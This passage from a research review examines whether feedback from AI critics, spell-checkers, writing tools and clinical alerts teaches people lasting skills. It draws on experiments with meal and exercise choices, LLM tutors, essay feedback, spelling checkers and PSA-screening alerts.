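In Experiment 2, critiquing clearly improved participants' decisions but taught them no more than right-or-wrong feedback did. Participants committed to an answer, then saw the recommendation and explanation, and could change their minds. The normalized change on the questions with help was 0.391, compared with 0.110 for right-or-wrong feedback. The learning score was 0.121 with critiquing and 0.157 with right-or-wrong feedback, a difference that could easily be chance. Feedback with an explanation produced a learning score of 0.354, and its lead over critiquing is too large to be easily explained by chance.

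People learned from the explanations when they received them as feedback, so the explanations themselves were good enough to teach. In Experiment 3, people also learned from an explanation given before they chose, as long as the Meal Assistant did not recommend an answer. They might read that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates and have to work out which meal this favoured. Their learning score of 0.342 was well above the 0.138 for right-or-wrong feedback and about equal to the score for feedback with an explanation. A replication with a new sample (the paper gives both 270 and 300 as its size) showed the same pattern.

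### Why choosing first did not help

Gajos and Mamykina had expected people to learn in Experiment 2 and offer three possible explanations for why people did not. People may have paid more attention to information from human experts than to the same information from an AI. They may have read direct feedback on their answer more carefully than advice that looked optional. Or they may have accepted or rejected the recommended answer without combining the explanation with what they knew.

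The last of these is plausible because participants could complete the task without reading the explanation. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) similarly notes that people who judge claims with an AI can copy its verdict and ignore the evidence if they trust it. In the feedback condition, by contrast, participants had no decision left to make, so the explanation was useful only for learning.

The first two explanations also have some support, because the Meal Assistant never gave a reliable flag. With only two meals to choose from, people who saw "Not quite" learned that they were wrong and which answer was right, while people who saw a recommendation for the other meal learned only that a fallible machine disagreed. Fraundorf and colleagues cite research on workplace feedback in which people doubted criticism from a source whose accuracy was in question. They also describe the hypercorrection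 effect, in which people remember a correction especially well if they had been confident in their mistake. People who suspect that the machine is wrong may not get this benefit.

Cabitza and Vicente compared advice with feedback more directly, in a simulated diagnostic task with 289 medical students. Some students received AI advice, with or without information about the AI's confidence, while others found out after each case whether they and the AI had been right. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, reports that they interpreted the results as showing that learning depended on the type of support. But the correct response was "positive" on every unaided test case that used the hidden diagnostic rule, so a student could have scored well either by learning the rule or by becoming more inclined to answer "positive".

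Evidence of this kind is scarce, particularly for tasks where people create something. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) lists ten studies of people working with AI that gave feedback on performance during the main task. Nine involved classifying or predicting things, such as sorting recyclables or predicting basketball results. Only one, on translating computer code, involved creating something.

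The meal experiments are limited because the decisions were trivial, the participants had no special expertise, and the final questions came within the same short session. The AI was always right, which makes the failure in Experiment 2 more striking, but the experiments don't show how people would cope with wrong explanations in Experiment 3. Green arrows also pointed to the recommended answer in the first two experiments and to the explanation in the third. Gajos and Mamykina think this mattered little, because people in the feedback condition learned from the explanations without any arrows.

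### Squaring this with the blood-bank tutor

The Transfusion Medicine Tutor also commented after students had committed to a choice, and its students improved a great deal. Several differences from the Meal Assistant experiments could explain this. The tutor's critiques identified what was wrong with a particular step, whereas the Meal Assistant gave the same explanation whether the person had chosen well or badly. The tutor flagged errors and gave reasons but didn't provide the answer, so students could not finish the case by copying. They also met the same kinds of error in case after case, while people in the meal experiments saw the explanation of each fact only once. Finally, the students were there to learn and had other teaching besides the critiques.

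The results are consistent with people learning from a reason when they need it to finish the task, or when they know that it concerns a real mistake they made. The tutor's critiques met both conditions. Withholding the answer cannot fully explain why people learned, because ordinary feedback in the meal experiments revealed the answer and people still learned from it. Experiment 3 did not test a critique without an answer, because its explanations came before people chose.

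Critics used at work may meet neither condition. The tutor used cases with known solutions, so its students had good reason to believe its critiques. A doctor often does not find out whether the critic was right about a patient. If the comment also offers an alternative, the doctor is in much the same position as the participants in Experiment 2. However, an expert with a real patient may well read the critic's reason more carefully than a volunteer looking at pictures of meals.

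### Comments that address a person's own mistake

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) suspected that the content of explanations was part of the problem. Most AI explanations list everything in favour of the machine's choice. Someone who would have chosen differently wants to know why the machine's choice is better than theirs. A contrastive explanation makes that comparison.

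In their experiment, 628 people recommended exercise for fictional characters. Natalie, for instance, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor and group activities. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but pilates is the better choice. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out whatever the two exercises have in common.

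The researchers generated these comparisons with a scoring formula. For a character $x$ and an exercise $y$, a list of numbers $g(x,y)$ records how well the exercise matches the character's fitness, goals and preferences. An expert's choices supplied a set of weights, $w_e$, for how much each feature should count. The contrast is:

$$\Delta g = w_e \circ g(x, y_{\text{AI}}) - w_e \circ g(x, y_{\text{person}})$$

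The symbol $\circ$ means that each feature is multiplied by its own weight. An entry in $\Delta g$ is positive if the AI's exercise is better on that feature and negative if the person's exercise is better. GPT-4, a language model, turned the entries into sentences. The person's exercise could be the one they had chosen. If they had not chosen yet, the program predicted a likely choice using a second set of weights that the researchers estimated from other laypeople's answers.

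Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 tasks in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The scores below are for the final five tasks, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Condition | What participants saw | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No recommendation or explanation | 32% |
| One-sided | The AI's choice and the reasons for it, before choosing | 39% |
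| Random contrast | The AI's choice compared with a random exercise, before choosing | 41% |
| Critique | The AI's choice compared with the participant's own, after choosing | 43% |
| Predicted contrast | The AI's choice compared with a likely human choice, before choosing | 47% |

The critique condition is the closest of these to a real critic. Its participants scored significantly higher than those without AI, by 11 percentage points, or about half a question out of five. But the critique's lead over the one-sided explanation was not significant. The predicted contrast, although a machine-first aid, did beat the one-sided explanation by 8 points, but its 4-point lead over the critique was not significant.

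The experiment supports the idea that an explanation should address the person's likely mistake, but it does not show that people have to commit to the mistake first. This somewhat weakens the view that machine critics teach because the person proposes an answer before the machine comments. Seeing a tempting wrong choice beside a better one may make people think about the difference, even if they never submitted the wrong one.

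The comparison with the no-AI group also needs some caution. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time, and their description suggests they applied this rule only in the conditions with AI. If so, the no-AI group kept some weak or inattentive participants like those excluded from the other groups. Adjusting for the first five tasks would correct some, but perhaps not all, of this imbalance. The comparisons among the four AI conditions do not have this problem.

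Three differences may explain why people learned from comments they received after choosing in the exercise experiment but not in the meal experiment. The exercise tasks involved the same few considerations, so a participant could see the same kind of reason many times in 14 tasks. The comments also referred to the participant's own choice whenever it differed from the AI's. Finally, the baselines differed, since meal participants in the weakest condition were at least told whether they were right.

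The critiques often misled people when the simulated AI was wrong. It gave a wrong recommendation on four of the 14 tasks, and people in the critique condition followed those recommendations 59% of the time, about as often as people who saw one-sided explanations first. Earlier studies had found that choosing first makes people less likely to follow bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that critiques lose this benefit because they directly oppose the person's own choice, which makes them more persuasive. The explanations contained true facts even when the recommendation was wrong, which presumably made them harder to resist.

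People also disliked being critiqued. They felt less competent, less in control and less connected to the AI than people who saw a contrastive explanation before choosing. How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, but an employer who chooses software by user satisfaction would probably still not choose the critic.

Both research groups found that some people benefited more than others. Predicted contrasts worked better for people who like to consider opposing views. They scored 52% afterwards, compared with 42% for people who are less inclined to do so. In the meal experiments, explanations without recommendations produced a learning score of 0.388 among people who enjoy effortful thinking and 0.255 among the rest. Designs that leave the thinking to the user may therefore be least helpful to people who tend to rely on a machine instead of thinking for themselves.

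### Language models that help too soon

The older critics gave whatever mix of flag, answer and reason their builders had programmed. A critic based on a language model can give any mix, so its default behaviour matters. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this default by having language models act as teachers watching a student solve a problem.

A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, simulated all the students. It wrote out its reasoning on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers, and got 43% right on its own. Four larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, acted as teachers and read the reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait or write one comment, after which the student continued from that point.

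The teachers commented in 90% of cases, after seeing an average of only 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded without help. The comments still raised the student's score, since about 26% of them turned a wrong answer into a right one and about 5% turned a right answer into a wrong one.

For comparison, 25 people did the same job on 30 of the brain teasers. They commented in 74% of cases, typically about three quarters of the way through, whereas the models commented on 94% of the same problems about a quarter of the way through. The comments also differed in content:

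| What the comment gave away | Human teachers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Most of the solution | 29.7% | 45.1% |
| The key idea | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Only that the current path was wrong | 7.2% | 0% |
| Only that the reasoning was sound | 5.4% | 0% |

The models gave away all or most of the solution in 59% of their comments, compared with 35% for the human teachers. The models never just flagged an error without saying more about it. In code debugging, the simulated student did better when it had to answer immediately after the comment than when it could continue reasoning. Teo and colleagues think this may be because the comments often contained the solution or made it easy to infer, so the student only had to extract it.

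The researchers also gave the simulated student a related problem, along with a record of the earlier one and the teacher's comment. Compared with having no record, the student's accuracy changed by −2 percentage points in mathematics, −4 in code debugging and +4 in brain teasers, none of which was a reliable difference. This is weak evidence about human learning, because the simulated student did not practise or remember anything and only received more text. A record of the earlier problem without a comment made no reliable difference either, so the test might have missed the benefit of even an excellent comment. The findings about how the models behaved as teachers are firmer, though they come from particular models, and newer ones may behave differently.

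Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary did little to make them hold back. Giving them more information made a much bigger difference. When they could read the whole attempt and knew whether its answer was right, they commented in 54% of cases, but in fewer than 3% of the cases where the student would have succeeded alone. A critic that waits for a finished proposal can also read the whole attempt, but at work it usually has no answer key.

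Delaying feedback may also help a person learn. Fraundorf and colleagues report that in laboratory studies, feedback given hours or days later often works better than immediate feedback, possibly because learners get used to checking their own work in the meantime. In classrooms, immediate feedback tends to work better, perhaps because busy students ignore comments on work they have already moved on from. A busy doctor may also ignore late feedback, and a late warning about a prescription could be dangerous.

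Another option is to comment on how people use the machine. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, some participants received feedback on their own thinking and learning (metacognitive feedback) while they practised with a language model. They asked the model for the solution on a smaller share of the practice problems and later did better on a test without it. A reward for effort had no significant effect on either measure. The model in that experiment was an assistant that supplied answers on request, so we don't yet know whether the same feedback would make people read a critic's reasons before accepting its corrections.

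## Whether automated feedback on writing improves the next piece

Most people first encounter automated criticism when they write. Spelling and grammar checkers have flagged errors in drafts for decades, and chatbots now comment on structure and argument too. Writers usually use such comments to revise the same text, and researchers often score only that revision. But a better revision is aided performance, because the writer had the comments while revising. To find out whether the writer has learned anything, researchers need to score a new text on a different topic, written without the machine.

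In Yan's (2024) *Comparing individual vs. collaborative processing of ChatGPT-generated feedback*, 117 second-year students of English at a Chinese university wrote three short essays over seven weeks. They drafted each essay alone, asked ChatGPT for feedback and then revised. One group worked through the feedback alone, while the others had help from a teacher, classmates or both. Three weeks later, everyone wrote an essay on a new topic without feedback. Raters marked all the essays out of 100 without knowing who had written them.

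| Help with ChatGPT's feedback | Essay 1, draft → revision | Essay 2, draft → revision | Essay 3, draft → revision | New essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 → 81.2 | 62.5 → 84.6 | 61.4 → 90.2 | 61.9 |
| Classmates | 65.1 → 76.8 | 67.6 → 79.9 | 68.1 → 80.3 | 69.2 |
| Teacher | 58.8 → 71.9 | 65.3 → 73.5 | 69.4 → 81.0 | 71.3 |
| Teacher and classmates | 66.2 → 73.7 | 69.9 → 79.6 | 71.3 → 83.8 | 73.5 |

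The students who worked alone with ChatGPT improved their drafts by 20 to 29 points, more than any other group. But their first drafts never improved, and their new essay was no better either. They seem to have got better at getting a good essay out of ChatGPT, or more willing to copy from it, without becoming better writers. They had good reason to use ChatGPT this way, since the essays counted towards their grade and they could earn bonus marks for using the feedback well.

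The group with a teacher's help is the best comparison for the students who worked alone, because it started 2.4 points behind them and finished 9.4 points ahead. The teachers showed students how to question ChatGPT's comments and check them for errors, but they may also have taught some writing. No group wrote the essays without ChatGPT. Seven weeks is a short time to improve at writing in a foreign language, so the students who worked alone might not have improved even without ChatGPT.

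### A better revision and an unchanged quiz

A randomised trial also found better revisions without clear signs of more learning. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied 354 students in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The students drafted two essays and revised each one after receiving comments from a teaching assistant.

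For the first essay, some of the assistants used a program called FeedbackWriter. It used the language model GPT-4o to check the draft against each item of the marking scheme and suggest a comment, which the assistant could use, edit or ignore. The other assistants had the same marking scheme and a stock of old comments, but no AI. The two groups swapped for the second essay. Students never saw the model's raw output, so the trial tested AI as an aid to human feedback.

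The model's instructions were to write questions that didn't reveal the answer. For example, if a student described how a tax affects consumers but forgot producers, the suggested comment was a question about who bears the burden of the tax, which left the student to work out what was missing.

Revisions scored 0.50 standard deviations higher when the assistants had the AI's suggestions, which is about 5 percentage points on the marking scheme, or two more items dealt with. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same procedure that had generated the suggestions. It agreed with a human expert on about 85% of judgements, but when it wrongly marked something as missing, a student who followed its comment would still have earned credit for the change. The AI-assisted feedback was also much longer, averaging 286 words against 157, so students may have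 benefited partly from more comments.

Lu and colleagues did not compare any later unaided essays. The closest measure was an optional quiz on the same economic concepts, which students could take the day after the final draft was due. The average score was 59% with AI-assisted feedback and 56% without. But the second essay's quiz was about 35 points harder than the first's, and it made up a larger share of the quizzes in the group without AI (59% against 49%). That imbalance alone would produce a gap of about 3 points. After adjusting for it and for other differences between the students, Lu and colleagues found no sign of an advantage for either kind of feedback.

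Their analysis also held the quality of the final draft constant, which is questionable because it would hide any learning that came from AI-assisted feedback improving people's revisions. But it could hardly have hidden much, since by their own estimates a revision that was 5 points better went with a quiz score only about half a point higher.

Lu and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice, since a typical item on the marking scheme came up only once in a revision. The blood-bank students, by contrast, met the same kinds of error in case after case. The trial also allowed a better test, because every student wrote a first draft of the second essay before receiving comments on it, and about half had received AI-assisted comments on the first essay. Lu and colleagues used those drafts as a baseline for measuring revision but did not compare them as evidence of learning.

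### Judging one's own draft first

Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, did test people on new writing without AI, and on a much larger scale. The participants were 1,176 first-year students in biology, chemistry and physics at four universities. Ates randomly assigned 48 course sections to four kinds of feedback, so everyone in a section received the same kind.

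The students wrote short scientific arguments that had to make a claim, support it with evidence and reasoning, and address limitations or other explanations. They completed three rounds of drafting, feedback and revision in six weeks. The AI feedback came from GPT-5, which was set up to point out weaknesses and ask questions but not to rewrite the text, unlike the AI in some experiments where people practised writing cover letters. About two weeks after the last round, the students wrote an argument on a new topic under supervision, without internet access.

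Raters scored both the essays and the final test from 4 to 16. The averages below allow for differences in the students' earlier performance.

| Feedback on each draft | Gain from draft to revision | New argument without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from two classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| AI comments straight away (direct) | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Own assessment of the draft, then AI comments (reflective) | 4.07 | 12.61 |
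| Own assessment, classmates' comments, AI comments, and a memo on which suggestions the student accepted (hybrid) | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Direct AI feedback produced better revisions than classmates' comments did, but not better new arguments. The students who had received it scored 0.36 points lower on the final test, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A university that compared only the revisions would have preferred the direct AI feedback.

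The direct condition is also the most like an ordinary critic, since the student proposes something and the machine comments on it. Students in the reflective condition also assessed their own draft against the marking scheme before seeing the AI's comments. They scored 1.15 points (0.39 standard deviations) higher on the new argument than the direct group, and also outscored the group with classmates' comments. The hybrid group scored slightly higher than the reflective group, but not by enough to distinguish the two.

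These results fit the worry, drawn from Bainbridge, that a machine critic takes over the checking and leaves people only the proposing. Self-assessment makes students check their own work before the machine does. Students in the classmates group also practiced checking by reviewing one another's drafts, which may be why they did about as well as students who got direct AI feedback. However, the final test scored only the arguments students wrote, not how well they could find faults in a draft.

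The AI's contribution to the reflective group's success is also unclear. No group assessed their own drafts and revised without AI comments, so self-assessment alone might have produced the whole benefit. The reflective and hybrid groups also did more work than the direct group, and Ates acknowledges that the extra time and effort could explain their lead. The experiment gives teachers good reason to ask for a self-assessment before turning on the AI, but little reason to think that students learn from the AI comments themselves.

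Ates also used a statistical analysis to explain the result. Students in the reflective condition made more use of the comments and planned their revisions more carefully, and Ates attributes a little under half of their lead over the direct group to these habits. This explanation is less convincing than the rest of the paper, because some of the measures relied on students' own reports and the margins of error appear too small. On a separate test of scientific concepts, the main analysis puts the reflective group's lead over the direct group between −0.02 and 0.38 standard deviations, a range that includes zero, while the analysis of habits puts the same lead between 0.08 and 0.28.

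In a comparison that Ates had not planned in advance, direct AI feedback fell furthest behind the reflective and hybrid versions among students who had started out less skilled at using feedback. In the meal experiments, explanations without recommendations had helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. Those participants could choose how hard to think about an explanation, whereas Ates's students had to complete the self-assessment. Tools that require this thinking may help people who would otherwise skip it, although Ates advises caution about the comparison.

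### What spell-checkers teach people to spell

Spell-checkers allow a more exact comparison between marking an error and supplying the correction, because spelling is either right or wrong, while essays vary in quality in many ways. Spell-checkers help people while they are switched on. MacArthur (1996), in *Spelling Checkers and Students with Learning Disabilities*, found that students aged roughly 10 to 13 corrected 9% of their errors unaided and 37% with a spell-checker. These figures measure aided performance and do not show whether the students could spell the words afterwards.

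Lin and colleagues tested that in 2017 with 88 Taiwanese university students of English. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore describe the experiment in detail in *Can a 'pedagogical' spellchecker improve spelling accuracy in L2 Spanish?* (2021). The students looked for 23 misspelled words in a text and tried to correct them. One group saw the errors underlined in red, a second also had a dictionary, a third had a drop-down menu of possible spellings instead, and a fourth had no help.

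A day later, the students proofread a similar text. All three groups that had seen red underlining were better at spotting errors than the group without help. Only those who had also used the dictionary or the menu were better at correcting them. Underlining an error apparently taught students which words looked wrong, but to learn the right spelling they needed a way to find it. The delay was only a day, though, and the students were correcting someone else's text.

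Blázquez-Carretero and Woore tested learners of Spanish on new writing. The learners, who were on a summer course, typed out dictated sentences once a day for five days. One group used Microsoft Word, which automatically corrected half of the errors under study and offered a menu for the other half. Another group used a checker that gave the correct spelling and a reason. If someone typed "differente", for instance, it explained that no Spanish word contains a double f and gave other examples. A third group had no spell-checker. The following Monday, 82 of the original 107 learners typed new sentences without any help, with 26 opportunities to make the errors under study.

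| Spell-checker during practice | Average errors before | Average errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Checker that explained errors | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| Microsoft Word | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| None | 10.5 | 8.8 |

The learners who had read explanations made far fewer errors than either of the other groups, despite spending no longer on the practice. The Word group did no better than the group without a checker once the researchers adjusted for starting scores. No group had a clear advantage on errors outside the patterns that the explaining checker covered. The learners had picked up particular spelling rules, but there was no sign that the feedback made them more careful spellers in general.

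Blázquez-Carretero and Woore also compared errors that Word corrects automatically with errors for which it offers a menu. They report that the Word group improved significantly on the errors with a menu but not on the autocorrected ones. They suggest that people often don't notice an automatic correction and so learn nothing from it, and they recommend that language learners turn autocorrect off.

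That recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The paper seems to have swapped two figures. It reports an average of 1.5 menu-type errors after practice for the Word group and 2.8 for the explaining-checker group, but neither figure fits that group's total. Switching them makes the totals add up, apart from rounding, and fits the reported effect sizes. If they were swapped, the Word group's menu-type errors fell from 4.5 to 2.8, while its autocorrected errors fell from 6.8 to 5.7. The first improvement is only about half an error larger than the second, and the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. The group without a checker also improved a little on both sets of words.

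Automated corrections can also be poor. *Learning to spell in second grade using the spelling checker* (2007) compared Dutch second-graders who typed words and got no feedback, were told only whether their spelling was right or wrong, or were given suggested spellings. Both kinds of feedback improved spelling more than typing alone. But suggestions helped more with native Dutch words than with words of foreign origin, for which the spelling checker's suggestions were considerably worse.

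### Averages across many studies

Meta-analyses of automated writing feedback can mislead if they combine revisions with new texts. ASCD's *How effective is AI in giving writing feedback*, an article for teachers, summarises one by Fleckenstein and colleagues (2023) that covers 20 studies and 2,800 students. The meta-analysis found a medium-sized benefit, but the outcome could be either a revision or a separate task that tested transfer. These outcomes can differ greatly, as they did for Yan's students who worked alone with ChatGPT. They gained 28.7 points when they revised their third essay, but their new essay scored 0.7 points higher than their first draft at the start. Averaging the two gives a gain of nearly 15 points, which is far from either result.

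A newer meta-analysis, *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026), is more helpful because it addresses transfer directly and describes it as small. It reports that feedback improved the deeper qualities of students' writing by 0.31 standard deviations at the end of the studies and by 0.54 in later tests. The later figure is encouraging, but a lasting effect on one kind of task may transfer little to another. Feedback from Grammarly and from Pigai, an automated marking service used in China, had statistically significant benefits, whereas feedback from ChatGPT did not. However, the differences between the tools were not significant, so these results do not show that ChatGPT's feedback is less effective.

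It is therefore most reasonable to expect a small benefit for new writing, and possibly a larger one when a tool explains recurring errors or when students must judge their own work first. The evidence is weakest on whether automated feedback helps more than practice alone. Yan and Ates each compared different kinds of feedback, but neither included students who wrote the same number of texts without feedback. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore did include such a group, but only for spelling. They planned a second test a week after the first, but could not use the results because almost half of the learners had dropped out by then, including many of the weaker spellers in the group without a checker.

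## Whether the improvement lasts after the critic is switched off

The writing and spelling experiments tested people at most about three weeks after practice, and the blood-bank studies had no delayed test. Medical reminders and alerts can be studied over a longer period, because clinics have run them for months and then turned them off while the same doctors kept treating patients. If repeated correction teaches a rule, doctors should still follow it after the messages stop.

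### Reminders that come before the decision

*Protocol-based computer reminders* (McDonald, 1976) reports an early trial at an outpatient clinic that compared how nine physicians worked with and without computer reminders. The program had 390 rules, mainly about conditions that drugs treat or can cause. For example, if a patient was taking a diuretic, it suggested checking blood potassium. One group of physicians had the reminders for about two months while the other did not, and then the groups swapped.

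The physicians acted on 51% of 327 events when they had a reminder and on 22% of 385 events when they did not. The order of the two periods made no significant difference. If the reminders had taught the rules, physicians who started with them should have done better in their later unaided period than physicians who had not yet seen them. With only nine physicians, the trial could have missed a modest lasting improvement, but the unaided rate of 22% was low enough that a large one was possible.

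McDonald concluded that many of the errors came from people's limits as data processors, not from correctable deficiencies. The level of training made no significant difference, although some physicians were in their first year after medical school and others in their third. Tang's *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man* adds that physicians probably accepted the reminders easily because the rules reflected what they already intended to do.

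A follow-up, *Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, Wilson and McCabe, 1980), tested whether giving physicians access to the reasons behind its reminders would help. The 31 interns, residents and nurse practitioners in the study responded to 38.4% of events with reminders and 19.8% without. Some reminders also cited medical articles, and the clinic kept copies on hand. The researchers expected practitioners who disagreed with a reminder to want to read the evidence against their view. Some wrote strong rejoinders on the printed reports, but nobody borrowed an article, and the citations did not change how often people responded.

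This is consistent with the evidence that people learn from explanations. A citation only points a busy doctor to where a reason can be found, whereas the blood-bank tutor displayed the reason while the student was looking at the relevant cells.

Physicians received McDonald's computer-printed reminders with the patient's form, before making any decision. The reminders were therefore closer to an aid that gives its advice first than to a critic, and the physicians had no decision of their own to compare with the advice. The finding that the benefit did not carry over may not apply to a critic that waits for the doctor to decide.

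### Alerts that respond to an order

An alert that appears when a doctor enters an order is much more like a critic. The Veterans Affairs health system in Los Angeles used one to discourage doctors from screening men aged 75 and over for prostate cancer with the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test. Guidelines advise against screening at that age because the harms outweigh the benefits. A doctor who ordered the test for such a man saw a message with the guideline and a request to reconsider if the test was for screening. The doctor could cancel the order or continue without giving a reason.

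In *Reducing PSA-Based Prostate Cancer Screening in Men Aged 75 Years and Older*, Shelton, Ochotorena and colleagues turned this alert on and off twice. In May 2012, the month before the alert started, doctors screened 6.7% of the eligible men who visited.

| Period | Alert | Screened in first month | Screened in last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2012 | On | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| September–December 2012 | Off | 3.8% | 5.0% |
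| January–April 2013 | On | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| May–August 2013 | Off | 4.4% | 6.6% |

By the end, the screening rate had returned to its level before the first alert. Shelton and colleagues had assumed that doctors would learn from the alert, but concluded that the doctors had learned little. Some of the rebound may have come from new residents who had never seen the alert, but residents staffed only a minority of the clinics.

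The monthly figures are weak evidence of some short-lived learning. If the alert had worked only by interrupting doctors, it should have had its full effect in the first month and lost it in the first month after removal. Instead, the rate kept falling while the alert was on and took months to climb back. Some doctors may have learned to stop ordering the test without the message, then later resumed. This is only a possibility, because monthly rates are noisy and the study had no comparison group. Ten days before the alert began, a national panel had also recommended against all PSA screening, which probably added to the first fall.

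A larger trial, *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024), had a comparison group. It randomly assigned 60 primary care practices, with 371 clinicians, to one of two groups. Both received a short online course about three kinds of unnecessary care in older patients. One group also received alerts for 18 months, from September 2020 to the end of February 2022.

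The alerts interrupted clinicians as they placed an order, so clinicians received the criticism after making their decision. The PSA message included the words "You are ordering a test that no guideline recommends", according to HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests*. Clinicians who went ahead with a PSA or urine test could type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. If they left it blank, the program inserted "No justification given". Clinicians who prescribed a flagged diabetes drug had to record whether they planned to reduce treatment, according to ACDIS's *Reducing overtreatment in geriatric patients may take sustained effort, research shows*.

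The table gives annual rates per 100 eligible patients. The effect of the alerts is the difference between the two groups' changes, adjusted for differences between the practices.

| Unnecessary care | Alerts and course: before → end | Course only: before → end | Effect of alerts | A year after the alerts ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA tests in men aged 76 or over | 32.0 → 28.5 | 28.2 → 32.4 | −8.7 | Rate had risen again |
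| Urine tests without a specific recorded reason in women aged 65 or over | 33.7 → 24.2 | 27.3 → 24.9 | −5.5 | Still lower than with the course only |
| Overtreatment of diabetes in patients aged 75 or over | 20.0 → 16.7 | 15.9 → 15.9 | −1.4 | No difference between groups |

The last column comes from a follow-up by Lucia Petito and colleagues, who tracked the practices for 12 months after the alerts ended. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that PSA testing rose in the group that had lost its alerts but not in the other group. Neither group's rate of urine testing changed meaningfully. The small advantage in diabetes treatment disappeared. ACDIS gives that advantage as 14.2 against 15.6 per 100 patients when the alerts ended.

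It is less clear how much of the PSA improvement lasted. ACDIS gives rates of 21% with alerts and 31.6% without at the end of the trial, and 26.2% in the alert group a year later. The first two are lower than the raw rates in the table, presumably because of statistical adjustment. If the comparison group stayed at 31.6%, about half of the gap between the groups remained. But Northwestern Feinberg School of Medicine's *Reducing Unnecessary Care With Electronic Alerts* describes the two groups' rates as similar by then, which would mean the comparison group had also improved. The 26.2% is also a 12-month average, so if clinicians were gradually returning to old habits, their rate by the end of the year would have been higher.

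The lasting result for urine tests has a different problem. The researchers counted a test as unnecessary if the record contained no diagnosis code that would explain it, so clinicians could improve by ordering fewer tests or by recording the reason more often, as Persell and colleagues acknowledge. Among all the women who visited, the alerts reduced urinalysis by only about 1 per 100, which suggests that better record-keeping accounts for much of the improvement. The lasting effect may therefore have been partly a habit of entering the right code. Similarly, Sumner's less experienced menu designers seemed to learn how to avoid comments more than how to design better menus.

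### From interruptions to quiet alerts

Clinicians who see too many alerts begin to ignore them, so hospitals have a practical reason to make alerts less intrusive. A quiet alert that appears on the screen without interrupting work could also serve as a halfway stage between a critic and no critic. If interruptions have taught clinicians what to do, a quiet alert might be enough to keep them doing it.

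Quiet alerts usually affect clinicians' behaviour much less than interrupting ones. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* reports a randomised trial of suicide-risk alerts in which clinicians decided to screen patients 18 times as often when the alert interrupted them. Pevnick, Li and colleagues (2013), in *A retrospective analysis of interruptive versus non-interruptive clinical decision support*, found that interrupting alerts about patients who needed isolation for an infection also affected clinicians more than quiet ones. They left open whether clinicians who had experienced the interruptions would respond better to a similar quiet alert later.

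Two hospital projects replaced interruptive alerts, but neither shows whether an improvement lasts without them. At the University of Iowa, an alert interrupted clinicians when a patient's medications had been on hold for more than 48 hours. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) reports that after the hospital stopped the alert from interrupting, clicks on it fell from 33,632 to 305 in six months. The typical hold lasted 85.6 hours, about as long as the 81.5 hours before the change. These similar times aren't evidence that clinicians retained a lesson, because the alert had achieved very little in the first place.

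The University of Rochester replaced an alert about COVID precautions with a less disruptive one, and the share of symptomatic patients with the right precautions rose from 23% to 61%. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* explains that the new software added the precautions automatically when a clinician ordered a COVID test for a patient with symptoms. This helps patients, but it doesn't show whether clinicians would remember the precautions themselves, and it may give them less chance to notice what they forgot.

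One study of switching a critic on, rather than off, gives weak evidence of learning. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes a health system that first ran an alert for patients with sinusitis invisibly, to record when it would have appeared, and then let it interrupt clinicians. Optimal prescribing rose from 7% to 30% of patients. The alert also appeared less often over time. Clinicians may have started to choose correctly before seeing it, but a fall in the number of patients with sinusitis would have the same effect. Clinicians typically dismissed the alert after seven seconds, long enough to read a rule but not to think much about it.

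None of these studies tested whether interruptions prepare people for quiet alerts. To find out, a hospital would have to give some clinicians interruptions for several months, switch them to quiet alerts, and compare them with clinicians who had quiet alerts from the start.

### Missing rules and forgotten ones

One explanation for the mixed results is that a critic can teach people a rule they do not know but cannot stop them from forgetting a rule they already know. The learners of Spanish who kept their improvement after a checker explained spelling rules had probably not known those rules before. McDonald's physicians presumably did know that diuretics can affect potassium. They overlooked it during crowded visits, and the reminders did not make later visits less crowded.

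PSA screening fits this explanation only in part, because many of the doctors were probably neither ignorant nor forgetful. Clinicians who overrode the alert most often said that the patient wanted the test, that an earlier result had been high, or that another clinician had asked for it. Persell told Northwestern's news service that PSA testing rose when "you take away the pressure of that electronic nudge". Such pressure can change what people do without changing what they know, and it ends when the alert is switched off. The comparison group's results are consistent with this, because its clinicians took a course on the harms of PSA screening and then ordered more of the tests.

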